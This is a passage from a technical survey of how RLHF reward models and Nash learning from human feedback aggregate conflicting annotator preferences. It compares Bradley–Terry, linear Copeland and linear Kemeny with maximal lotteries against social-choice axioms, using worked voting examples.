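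LCPO satisfies PO by construction. It also satisfies PMC, because it returns the Copeland ranking whenever that ranking is attainable. Ge and colleagues prove that it satisfies majority consistency, meaning that a response ranked first by more than half the annotators also comes first in the result. They also prove winner monotonicity, meaning that the top response stays on top if an annotator moves it up. But LCPO, like Copeland, does not satisfy consistency, which Ge and colleagues call separability.

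These guarantees apply to the reward, and Halpern and colleagues caution that they may not hold for the trained policy. If everyone prefers a to b, training on a reward that satisfies PO multiplies a's probability by a larger factor than b's. The trained policy can still produce b more often if the starting model rarely produced a.

LCPO needs only the majority directions and unanimous preferences, which developers could estimate from samples without collecting complete rankings. But it assumes that some weights respect every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each annotator's ranking is attainable. *Axiom Satisfiability* objects that nobody can check this assumption without collecting complete rankings. If the assumption fails, LCPO may be unable to fill even the first position.

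The alternative in *Axiom Satisfiability* always returns an answer. It gives each response c its own correction ε_c, so that the reward becomes ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c. The method first drops some majorities to break any cycles. A linear program then finds the smallest total correction that correctly orders every unanimous pair and as many majority pairs as possible. A new response has no correction, so developers can use only θ to score it. A second version therefore adds a penalty for pairs that θ alone ranks incorrectly.

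The same paper tests this version on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people with differing opinions. Five people ranked four statements on each question. A frozen text encoder turned each statement into 768 features, and one set of weights scored all 2,000 statements across 500 questions. Bradley–Terry training reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of other majority preferences, compared with 0.44% and 1.72% for the linear program.

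Both methods used the same features, so the features can't explain most of the unanimous preferences that Bradley–Terry reversed. This is the clearest evidence that the problem occurs outside constructed examples. However, the test scored each method on the comparisons used to fit it, so it doesn't show which would do better on new statements. Majority reversals are also unsurprising for Bradley–Terry, which isn't designed to follow majorities.

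### Linear Kemeny

Kemeny's rule seems easier to adapt because it already chooses the best ranking from a set. Linear Kemeny restricts that set to attainable rankings and chooses the one with the fewest disagreements. The number of disagreements is not a convex loss, so the theorem about convex losses does not cover this rule.

Ge and colleagues prove that linear Kemeny satisfies PMC and separability, for the same reasons as the unrestricted rule. They also prove that, unlike the unrestricted rule, it violates PO and majority consistency.

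Their counterexample has 20 responses, seven features and six annotators. Responses 1 and 2 always come at the top, followed by six groups of three in a fixed order. The order within each group depends on two of the weights:

- 1 ranks above 2 if θ₁ > θ₂;
- the first group of three is in its usual order if θ₂ > θ₃, the next if θ₃ > θ₄, and so on;
- the last group is in its usual order if θ₇ > θ₁.

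These conditions are circular, so no weights can satisfy all of them. Each annotator reverses a different group of three and leaves everything else in the usual order, so all six rank response 1 first and response 2 second.

A ranking that puts 2 above 1 and leaves all the groups in their usual order disagrees with all six annotators about that pair. It also disagrees with one annotator about three pairs in each of the six groups, which adds 18 disagreements, for a total of 24. A ranking that puts 1 above 2 has to reverse at least one group. Reversing a group means disagreeing with five annotators about three pairs, which adds 15 disagreements, and the other five groups add another 15, for a total of at least 30. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks 2 first, although everyone prefers 1.

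In ordinary voting, Kemeny aggregation never involves this trade-off, because it can rank 1 above 2 without changing anything else. Here, the reward model's shared weights tie the order of 1 and 2 to the order of other responses, and a unanimous preference counts as only six votes in the total.

The count above shows that linear Kemeny violates PO, although An and colleagues list it as satisfying PO in a table comparing methods for linear rewards. According to the caption, the table's entries combine earlier papers with standard facts from social choice, where every ranking is attainable and Kemeny does satisfy PO. The same row lists the rule as failing to rank a majority's favourite first, which is true only when some rankings are unattainable, so the row mixes the two settings. The table also lists Bradley–Terry and rules based on majority directions as satisfying PO, which is likewise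 true only when rewards are unrestricted.

| Method | PO, any ranking attainable | PO, linear rewards | PMC, any ranking attainable | PMC, linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on every vote | yes | no | no | no |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kemeny | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LCPO | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The Soft Kemeny loss approaches linear Kemeny as its temperature falls, so with linear rewards it can also overrule a unanimous preference.

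Restricting linear Kemeny to rankings that respect unanimous preferences restores PO but loses separability. In the example, the restricted rule has to reverse one of the groups, and may choose the ranking of the annotator who reverses the first one. Suppose two more annotators share that ranking and a third puts 2 above 1. The restricted rule returns the same ranking for these three annotators alone. But in the merged pool of nine, the preference for 1 over 2 is not unanimous, so the restriction no longer applies. Putting 2 first now produces 32 disagreements and the earlier ranking produces 34, so the rule puts 2 first even though eight of the nine annotators put 1 first.

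The linear structure can also help, at least when a rule can return a lottery over responses instead of using a scalar reward. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) measures rules by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the rule's average utility. If the features are known and utilities are linear in them, the distortion of the paper's lottery rule grows only with the square root of the number of features.

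### More flexible rewards and better-spread data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that these failures can still occur with a more flexible reward model. They keep the annotators' reward functions linear but allow the learned reward to be any polynomial of degree k in the features. For every k, Bradley–Terry training violates both PO and PMC on some dataset. The datasets need only two features, three annotators and k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for quadratic rewards and 112 for polynomials of degree ten.

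In the construction, two annotators want more of the first feature and one wants more of the second. All three prefer a response at (δ, δ), where δ is a small positive number, to one at (0, 0). They disagree about all other pairs, because the remaining responses trade one feature against the other. As the first feature rises from one of these responses to the next, the second usually falls by more, so their sum tends to fall.

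Hollender and Kraiczy place these responses so that the reward −x₁ − x₂ fits the disputes perfectly, and they include enough responses that no other polynomial of degree k fits as well. The disputes therefore determine the reward completely. This reward falls as either feature increases, so it ranks (0, 0) above (δ, δ), even though everyone prefers (δ, δ).

They prove a similar result for small neural networks with a single hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters, although only for PO, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers. In all these results, the size of the model is fixed first, and a dataset is then chosen on which it fails. For any given dataset, a flexible enough model would satisfy PO, since Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by Borda score.

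Hollender and Kraiczy also consider changing the data. For a linear annotator, a comparison between a and b depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines which response the annotator prefers, while its length affects only how strongly the comparison influences the loss. In the six-response example, the difference between a and c is 20 times as long as the difference between c and c′. Rescaling every difference to length 1 is enough to put c′ above c in that case.

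Rescaling is not sufficient in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards satisfy PO if comparisons also cover every direction evenly and at least two annotators have different preferences. With such symmetrical data, and for weights of a given length, each annotator's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's weights. If everyone prefers some direction of change but θ ranks it the wrong way, θ can be turned closer to every annotator's weights at once. This lowers the loss for all of them, so θ was not optimal.

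Unlike LCPO's guarantee, this one extends to responses outside the training data. Covering every direction evenly is not enough by itself, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with an example in which the length of a comparison depends on its direction and Bradley–Terry still violates PO. Lengths can vary without harm if they vary in the same way for every direction and annotator. Developers can equalise the lengths with a simple calculation, but spreading the directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Even coverage would be hard to achieve with hundreds or thousands of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much data it would take.

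Uniform data does not restore PMC, and whether it should is debatable. Under PMC, a bare majority would again control the whole result, whereas many developers would prefer a compromise. If annotators split 51% to 49% between two sets of weights, for example, a shift of two percentage points would force the reward to switch completely.

They also propose treating principles as voters instead of people. Under a constitution that values helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each principle would "vote" for the response that satisfies it better. PO would require a higher reward for any response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another. PO is more relevant in practice here, because three principles agree far more often than hundreds of annotators do. Linear preferences are also more plausible for principles, since some research suggests that language models represent certain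 concepts as directions in their internal features. PMC is harder to defend here, because helpfulness and honesty could together outvote harmlessness on any comparison.

### Reward models that learn their features

The main objection to these results is that real reward models don't have fixed features, because developers usually train the underlying language model along with the final layer. Training can then move c and c′ apart, or produce a feature that distinguishes them, until the reward respects the unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues present their model as a way to understand and compare methods and do not claim to improve on existing RLHF.

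The objection is correct about any particular counterexample, because a large network could memorise the right order for six responses, or for 112. But a memorised order does not help with new prompts. A network that generalises has to treat similar responses alike, which ties their rewards together much as fixed features do. Hollender and Kraiczy's results on polynomials and neural networks support this argument, although their theorem about networks assumes fixed input features and covers a much simpler design than a transformer.

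Richer features can also expose a majority cycle, which no scalar reward can fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example with three responses, each winning two thirds of the votes against the next in the cycle. The cycle appears in the data when the features distinguish all three responses. If the features don't distinguish two of them, the reward has to give those two the same score, and the fit loses information about people's preferences.

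The paper proves that the reward model's excess loss splits exactly into these two parts. In experiments on ratings of jokes, preferences for sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, adding features reduced the information lost but increased the loss from inconsistent majorities. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The paper also proves that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best balance. These results measure how well a reward fits, not how often it violates PO, but they imply that learning better features can make more rankings attainable while leaving fewer cases in which PMC requires anything.

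In the six-response example, the fitted reward wrongly puts c above c′, but only by about 0.018. If the starting model produces both equally often, the trained policy produces c about 1.2 times as often as c′ with β = 10, and 2.4 times as often with β = 50. Here, and in the counterexamples for polynomials and neural networks, the reversed pair has nearly identical features. Such responses will often be near-paraphrases, so reversing them does little harm. A reversal can do harm when responses with similar features differ in an important way, such as two sets of medical instructions that differ by one word. The counterexamples for majority directions and linear Kemeny are less reassuring, because they reverse unanimous preferences between responses with very different features.

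The deliberation experiment can't show how common harmful reversals are in practice, because its encoder was frozen. A more direct test would be to train a complete reward model, including its encoder, on comparisons each labeled by several annotators, then count the unanimous preferences it reverses on unseen prompts.

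## Maximal lotteries and Nash learning: dropping the scalar reward

A more expressive reward model can produce more rankings, but no scalar reward can represent a majority cycle. Maximal lotteries avoid this problem by giving each response a probability instead of a rank. This suits language models, whose policies are already probability distributions over responses. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy towards such a lottery without first fitting a scalar reward.

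### A game with majority margins as payoffs

Imagine a game in which two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice. If one picks a and the opponent picks b, the opponent pays M(a,b), the majority margin of a over b. A negative margin reverses the payment. Both players may randomise. If they draw their responses from distributions p and q, the expected payoff to the player using p is

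Σ p(a) · q(b) · M(a,b), summed over all a and b.

A distribution p is a maximal lottery if this sum is at least zero for every q. Game theorists call it a maximin strategy because it maximizes the player's worst expected payoff. No player can guarantee more than zero, since the opponent could copy their strategy. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that some strategy guarantees zero, so a maximal lottery always exists.

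Take the cycle among eleven annotators, in which A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. It is enough to check the lottery against each single response, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of these. In votes, the expected margins are:

- against A: −3p(B) + p(C);
- against B: 3p(A) − 7p(C);
- against C: −p(A) + 7p(B).

All three are zero when p(C) = 3p(B) and p(A) = 7p(B), so the lottery gives A probability 7/11, B 1/11 and C 3/11. B, the Borda winner, gets the lowest probability.

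In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's share is small because only one vote separates A and C. Oddly, a response can become less likely when it wins by more. If B's majority over C grew from 7 votes to 9 and the other margins stayed the same, B's probability would fall from 1/11 to 1/13, and A's would rise from 7/11 to 9/13. The larger loss to B makes C a riskier choice, which raises A's probability because only C beats A.

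The idea goes back to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) set out its main properties in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, so the five annotators' lottery always returns A. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no exact ties, the lottery gives positive probability to more than one response. A response that everybody ranks below some other response gets probability 0. The lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd and almost always unique when it is even. The exceptions involve ties. If two responses split the votes equally, for example, every mixture of them is maximal. For a fixed list of responses, a linear program finds the lottery quickly.

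### Merged pools and copied responses

Kemeny's rule chose A from each of two pools of annotators, but C from the merged pool. Maximal lotteries avoid this inconsistency. The first pool has a cycle, so its lottery gives A a probability of only 7/11, while the second pool's lottery gives A a probability of 1. Because the two lotteries differ, consistency doesn't constrain the merged result. When two pools do share a maximal lottery, it is also maximal for the merged pool.

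Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that combines this kind of consistency with a strong requirement about copies. Adding variants of a response must leave the probabilities of all other responses unchanged, and the variants must split the original's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. The original theorem represents the electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends it to finite numbers of individual voters.

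Rewording C in the eleven-annotator example illustrates the second axiom. One exact copy of C was enough to make Copeland choose B, and four versions of C made Kemeny choose B too. Under the maximal lottery, A keeps its probability of 7/11 and B keeps its 1/11 however many copies of C there are. If a majority prefers one version of C to all the others, that version gets the full 3/11.

Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate clone can change the lottery even if it is arbitrarily close to the original. For example, if 501 of 1,001 annotators prefer A to B, A has probability 1. Then somebody adds B′, a slightly better rewording of B, and one annotator who preferred A to B prefers B′ to A. If most annotators also prefer B′ to B, B′ is the Condorcet winner, and all the probability moves from A to B′. This happens because A and B are nearly tied. When margins are larger, a small enough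 change in them moves the lottery only slightly.

Other voting rules have the same weakness. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that guarantees for exact clones generally fail for approximate ones under instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs, although both rules often behaved well on real data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses lotteries to compare AI models when preferences are uncertain, partly extends the guarantee for maximal lotteries. It proves that its version is also unaffected by adding a model that is strictly worse than an existing one.

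### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program requires a list of responses and the margin for every pair, but a language model can produce too many responses to list. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the table of margins with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and estimates P(y≻y′), the probability that a random person prefers y to y′. The model can represent cyclic preferences because it compares responses without scoring each one separately.

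The preference of one policy over another is the average of P(y≻y′) when y comes from the policy π and y′ from its rival π′. NLHF looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π≻π′).

When two copies of this policy, π*, play each other, neither can gain by changing strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Since each copy wins half the time, π* wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy.

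Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this policy is a maximal lottery. If nobody is indifferent, or if each indifferent annotator counts as half a vote for each response, the margin M(a,b) equals 2P(a≻b) − 1, where P(a≻b) is the win rate of a over b. Doubling every payoff and subtracting 1 doesn't change which strategy is best, so the game played with win rates has the same solution as the game played with margins. Training data usually record only which response somebody selected, but the result still holds if indifferent people choose at random. Indifferent people who tend to pick the first response would violate that assumption, so developers should randomise the order.

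Preference models have another advantage over Bradley–Terry rewards. In the five-annotator example, the Bradley–Terry reward ranked either B or A first, depending on how often C appeared in the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a preference model learns the same P(A≻B) however often C appears. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the model's accuracy still depends on which pairs annotators compared.

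They also argue that the lottery responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, three types of people have preferences that form a cycle when combined. If the types make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. Unpenalised RLHF gives one response all the probability, and switches to another if the first type becomes slightly more common than the others. But the lottery can also jump when a majority reverses. With the eleven annotators, shrinking C's majority over A towards zero moves the lottery towards 70% for A and 30% for C. As soon as A has the majority, A gets 100%.

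Maura-Rivero and colleagues also credit maximal lotteries with a probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, citing a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt. This independence applies to the collective comparison of two lotteries, which depends only on the responses in them, and does not extend to the probabilities in the winning lottery. For example, moving B to the bottom of all eleven rankings, which changed the Copeland and Kemeny results, also raises C's probability from 3/11 to 1.

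### One training algorithm, step by step

Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a method that improves a distribution in small multiplicative steps. The algorithm includes a KL penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training. This τ plays the same role as 1/β in RLHF. For one prompt, each round t has three steps:

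1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference: π̃(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
2. Compute each response's win rate against this opponent, P(y≻π̃).
3. Set the new policy to π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃(y) · exp(η · P(y≻π̃)), so that responses with higher win rates gain probability.

Suppose the algorithm runs on the eleven annotators' cycle, with a reference that produces A, B and C equally often, τ = 0.1, and η = 2/(τ(t+2)) for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the first round, the opponent is the reference. Counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win, A's win rate against the reference is 53.0%, B's is 56.1% and C's is 40.9%. The new policy produces A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%.

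B leads at first because a win rate against evenly mixed responses is a Borda score. But the second opponent produces C less often, which hurts B because B does best against C. After two rounds, A and B are almost level at 45%, and after three, A leads by 49% to 40%. The process settles at about 52% for A, 31% for B and 17% for C. These figures differ from 7/11, 1/11 and 3/11 because of the penalty.

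*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes the same pattern in a simpler algorithm. The first step matches RLHF in which the reward for each response is its average preference over the reference policy's responses. Cycles in the preferences begin to affect the result at the second step. If preferences are nearly transitive, the first two steps capture most of the effect.

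Nash-MD therefore still gives each response a single number in each round, its win rate, but this number changes with the opponent, whereas the reward in RLHF usually stays fixed while the policy trains. In the five-annotator example, B leads only while C is common. As the policy improves under Nash learning, C becomes rarer and A overtakes B.

Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). This bound is weak when the penalty τ is small. With τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, although the policy in the small example gets close to the equilibrium much sooner.

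Computing a win rate for every possible response is infeasible with a real language model. The practical version samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent, then uses the preference model to compare them. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make the policy's response more likely if its win probability, minus the penalty, is above 50%. The mixing weight can be chosen freely. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the policy plays against itself when the reference has no weight, and only against the reference when it has full weight.

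### Self-play and the problem of going round in circles

The obvious approach, training each policy to beat the previous one, never settles when preferences form a cycle. A policy that mostly produces A loses to one that mostly produces C, which loses to one that mostly produces B, which loses to the first. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash learning to image generators, therefore adds a second penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

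Without the reference penalty, mirror descent keeps circling the equilibrium even with smaller steps, and only the average of the policies along the way converges to it. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out that this is awkward for language models, because to use the average, a developer has to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each query.

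Several well-known methods have this limitation in theory, though developers normally deploy the last version anyway. They differ mainly in how they update the policy:

- SPO, by Swamy and colleagues (2024), samples several responses from the current policy. It scores each by its average win rate against the others and uses these scores as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning.
- SPPO, by Wu and colleagues (2024), avoids the reinforcement learning step. It fits the change in each response's log-probability directly to how far its win rate exceeds 50%. Confusingly, both abbreviations stand for "self-play preference optimization".
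- Direct Nash Optimization, by Rosset and colleagues (2024), turns each round into a comparison problem similar to DPO. It trains on pairs of responses in which one has a clearly higher win rate.

Later methods aim for last-iterate convergence, a guarantee about the final policy. Nash-MD has this guarantee only for the penalised game. Wang and colleagues solve that game, make its solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Each new solution is closer to an equilibrium of the original game, and the sequence converges to one. The penalty keeps each stage stable without permanently tying the policy to the starting model.

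*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses a look-ahead step instead. The algorithm first computes the policy an ordinary update would produce, then updates the current policy using that predicted policy as the opponent, which dampens the circling. EGPO takes on the order of 1/ε rounds to come within ε of an equilibrium of the original game, compared with 1/ε² for SPO and SPPO. The analysis also covers noisy estimates of win rates, which shift the point where training converges but don't slow it down.

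These theorems treat the policy as a table in which the probability of each response can be adjusted independently. Updating a neural network changes many probabilities at once, just as updating a reward model changes many rewards, so none of the guarantees carries over exactly.

### What the KL penalty does to the guarantee

With a penalty, the game always has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

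π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y≻π)/τ).

Every response that the reference can produce therefore keeps some probability, even one that loses to every other response. The equilibrium is no longer a maximal lottery, and a Condorcet winner no longer gets probability 1. The table gives the solution of this equation for both examples, again with a reference that produces A, B and C equally often.

| Penalty τ | Five annotators: A / B / C | Eleven annotators: A / B / C |
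|---|---|---|
| none | 100% / 0% / 0% | 64% / 9% / 27% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% / under 0.1% / under 0.1% | 65% / 11% / 24% |
| 0.1 | 64% / 31% / 5% | 52% / 31% / 17% |
| 1 | 36% / 37% / 27% | 35% / 35% / 30% |

With a strong penalty, Nash learning returns to the Borda order and so resembles the method it was meant to replace. B becomes the most likely response when τ exceeds about 0.43 for the five annotators and 0.47 for the eleven. The policy then stays so close to the reference that C remains common, and B gains probability because it beats C. If the reference rarely produced A, B would become the most likely response at smaller values of τ.

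The equation has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy, with P(y≻π) in place of the reward. A scalar for each response could therefore describe the finished policy, but that scalar depends on the policy itself, so a developer can't fit it to the comparisons in advance.

Removing the penalty would be risky, because the preference model is only reliable on responses similar to those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues' method of updating the reference recovers the original equilibrium in theory, but it lets the policy drift further from the model that produced the data. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning with the penalty keeps its bound on lost average utility relative to policies equally close to the reference.

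### Which payoffs keep the policy within the Smith set

One response will rarely beat every other in the space of all possible texts. A natural substitute for such a Condorcet winner is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the set's only member. In the eleven-annotator cycle, the set contains all three responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that for a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries that majorities prefer to any response outside it. However, a Smith set can include a response that everyone ranks below another member, and the maximal lottery never returns such a response.

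Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much the payoff can change before these properties fail. They replace P(y≻y′) with Ψ(P(y≻y′)), where Ψ is some function, and assume that no pair is exactly tied. The policy always chooses a Condorcet winner if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

The payoff therefore only has to distinguish winning from losing. Keeping all the probability inside the Smith set is harder. If Ψ is continuous at ½, it requires the second inequality above and

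Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t.

This makes the game symmetric: relative to a tie, a win earns exactly as much as the corresponding loss costs.

With a logarithmic payoff, Ψ(t) = log t, the equilibrium policy can produce responses outside the Smith set. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each majority is 90%, and each of them also beats a fourth response by 51% to 49%. The Smith set consists of the first three. Against an even mixture of these three, each of them has an average payoff of −1.03, because log 0.1 is so low. The fourth response gets 49% against each and has a payoff of −0.71. The equilibrium policy therefore always produces the fourth response, although majorities prefer each of the other three.

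The same condition applies to errors in the preference model, because training uses only the model's estimates. These have to satisfy P(y≻y′) + P(y′≻y) = 1, with P(y≻y) = ½. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee this, including the one in the original NLHF paper. When a network reads two responses in order, its estimate can depend on which comes first. A constant bonus for the first response is harmless because it adds the same amount to every payoff, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. A bonus that varies with the responses can push the policy outside the Smith set. Developers can enforce the condition by running the model on both orders and averaging P(y≻y′) with 1 − P(y′≻y), but the estimates must still favor the response the majority prefers.

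Many payoffs pass the test, and they can give very different lotteries. For the eleven annotators:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes, t | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Log-odds, log(t/(1−t)) | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Cubed margin, (2t−1)³ | 92% | 0.3% | 7% |
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Log-odds connect the two families of methods because, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, they equal r(a) − r(b), and the best strategy is to choose the response with the highest reward. The share of votes is the best justified as a voting rule, because its lottery is the only one that satisfies both axioms in Brandl and colleagues' theorem. Someone who rejects their requirement about merging pools has no clear reason to prefer 64% for A to 33% or 92%.

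### Is it fair to answer at random?

A maximal lottery settles a contested question by chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that this would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but note that ancient Athens chose officials by lot and considered this a mark of democracy. They think lotteries are easier to accept when little depends on chance and when the decision recurs, as when coworkers choose where to have lunch. They cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives, in which maximal lotteries randomize over fewer than four on average.

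A language model answers the same kinds of question millions of times, so the answers its users receive will roughly match the lottery's probabilities. But somebody who asks once whether to confront their employer gets a single draw, and it doesn't help them that other people received different advice.

The lottery's proportions also match people's preferences poorly. Four of the eleven annotators rank B first, but the lottery produces B only 9% of the time. Two rank C first, and C appears 27% of the time. If fairness means that each group gets its favourite answer in proportion to its size, a better rule is random dictatorship, which picks one annotator at random and returns their first choice. It would return A 45% of the time, B 36% and C 18%. When only two responses are available and 51% of annotators prefer one of them, the maximal lottery always returns that response, so the other 49%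 never get their favourite. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth payoff can guarantee that the equilibrium matches a chosen target policy, such as one that reflects the full spread of preferences.

Munos and colleagues suggest that a nearly even mixture reflects diverse preferences better than a single answer does, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues say the same of a symmetric cycle. In those examples no response has stronger support than the others, so giving each an equal chance is hard to fault. The case for the lottery is weaker in the eleven annotators' cycle. Always answering A would give 45% of annotators their first choice and 36% their last, while the lottery gives 37% their first choice and 37% their last. The lottery's advantage is that no alternative beats it on average, whereas C beats A by six votes to five. This protects the rule against complaints from a majority,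 but it is a weak reason to tell individual users that they have been treated fairly.

Koriyama and Liang raise the related objection that preparing for the strongest possible opponent is too pessimistic for a language model. In the five-annotator example, worst-case reasoning favours A and averaging favours B, so this is largely the dispute between Condorcet and Borda in different terms.

### Is it coherent?

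The lottery selects a whole response at random, so each response can still be coherent. Language models normally sample their output anyway. A conversation can also stay consistent, because the earlier messages are part of the next prompt. But answers may be inconsistent across conversations, because the equilibrium treats each prompt separately and the objective doesn't link the answer to one question with the answer to a rephrased version of it.

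Randomizing between responses does little harm when they differ only in tone or are all good summaries. But if they make incompatible claims, such as that eating meat is wrong and that it is permissible, the assistant will contradict itself from one user to the next. No annotator holds this mixed position, and a user who asks twice has reason to doubt both answers. A developer could restore consistency by drawing one response and using it for everyone, but this would be fair only in the sense that each response had a chance of being drawn. Ordinary deployment settings can also undo the lottery by accident. If the assistant always returns the most likely response, a 64% chance of A becomes 100%.

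Often a better response is available. An answer that explains the main positions on eating meat is also a candidate. If majorities prefer it to each one-sided answer, it is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always returns it. Halpern and colleagues list other ways to handle disagreement, including showing several answers, drafting a consensus statement and adapting to the individual user. For the person panicking about a presentation, the model could ask whether they want reassurance or a plan. The case for a lottery is strongest when the model has to give one answer, knows nothing relevant about the user, and has no compromise that a majority would accept.

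## When the rules give different answers, and how often

Whether replacing Bradley–Terry training with a majority method changes which response comes first depends on the pairwise shares P(a≻b). Some patterns in these shares guarantee that both methods rank the responses the same way.

### When the rankings coincide

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c. Each condition in the table restricts the share who prefer a to c. The last column assumes that no pair is tied and that the reward model can express any ranking.

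| Condition | Requirement | P(a≻c) in the example | Rules that return the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | The log-odds of a over b and of b over c add up to those of a over c | exactly 78% | Borda, Copeland, Kemeny |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(a≻c) is at least as large as both P(a≻b) and P(b≻c) | at least 70% | Borda, Copeland, Kemeny |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A majority prefers a to c | more than 50% | Copeland, Kemeny |

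Under all three conditions there is a Condorcet winner, which the maximal lottery also returns. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the shares fit the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and Nash learning without a KL penalty end at the same response.

Weak transitivity means that there are no majority cycles, and Clémençon and Irurozki need nothing more for Kemeny to match Copeland. Strong transitivity brings Borda into line as well. Suppose a majority prefers a to b, and take any third response c:

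- If b beats c, strong transitivity gives a at least as large a share against c as b gets.
- If c beats a, it gives c at least as large a share against b as against a, so a again does at least as well as b.
- If c loses to a and beats b, a does better.

So a has the higher average win rate whatever mix of responses developers sample, and paraphrases can't reverse the order.

The five annotators violate strong transitivity. Since 60% prefer A to B and everyone prefers B to C, the condition requires everyone to prefer A to C, but only 60% do. B and C are so similar that all five can see which is better, while both differ from A in a way that divides people. Language models produce many such variants of the same answer, so strong transitivity is a demanding assumption for divisive prompts.

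Large majorities can also make the rules agree on the top response. If annotators compare all pairs of m responses equally often, a Condorcet winner that gets more than a fraction 1 − 1/m of the votes in every comparison also has the highest Borda score. This threshold is two thirds for three responses, which A's 60% doesn't reach, and 90% for ten.

### Does one label per pair help?

Xiao and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF respects majorities when exactly one person labels each pair, though each majority is then a single vote. Their theorem also assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt, which is fairly realistic because an annotator who ranks all the responses covers every pair. The assumption also holds when a prompt has only two responses, but the theorem then guarantees only that the chosen response gets the higher reward.

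The link to the wider population is much weaker. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response, the Condorcet winner, to each of the others, and a different random person labels each pair. The Condorcet winner then wins all its labeled comparisons 22% of the time with four responses and 1.7% of the time with nine. Even if 80% prefer it, the figures are only 51% and 17%.

Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF can still violate PO under their assumption. If three responses have one label per pair and the labels form a cycle, RLHF gives all three the same reward, even though each label favours one response over another.

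### Cycles when rankings are random

Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries give the same result unless majority preferences contain a cycle or tie, so how much the choice between them matters depends on how often these occur. Liu and colleagues argue that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

If there are three responses and the proportions of annotators who hold each of the six possible rankings are drawn at random, about 6% of the resulting mixtures contain a cycle and so have no Condorcet winner. By a standard calculation in voting theory, another 8% or so have a Condorcet winner that Borda does not rank first.

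Their theorem covers n responses and a panel of at least three annotators, each of whom draws a ranking at random and independently of the others. In the simplest version every ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture. A more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response i a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle is at least

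1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of annotators and on the bounds.

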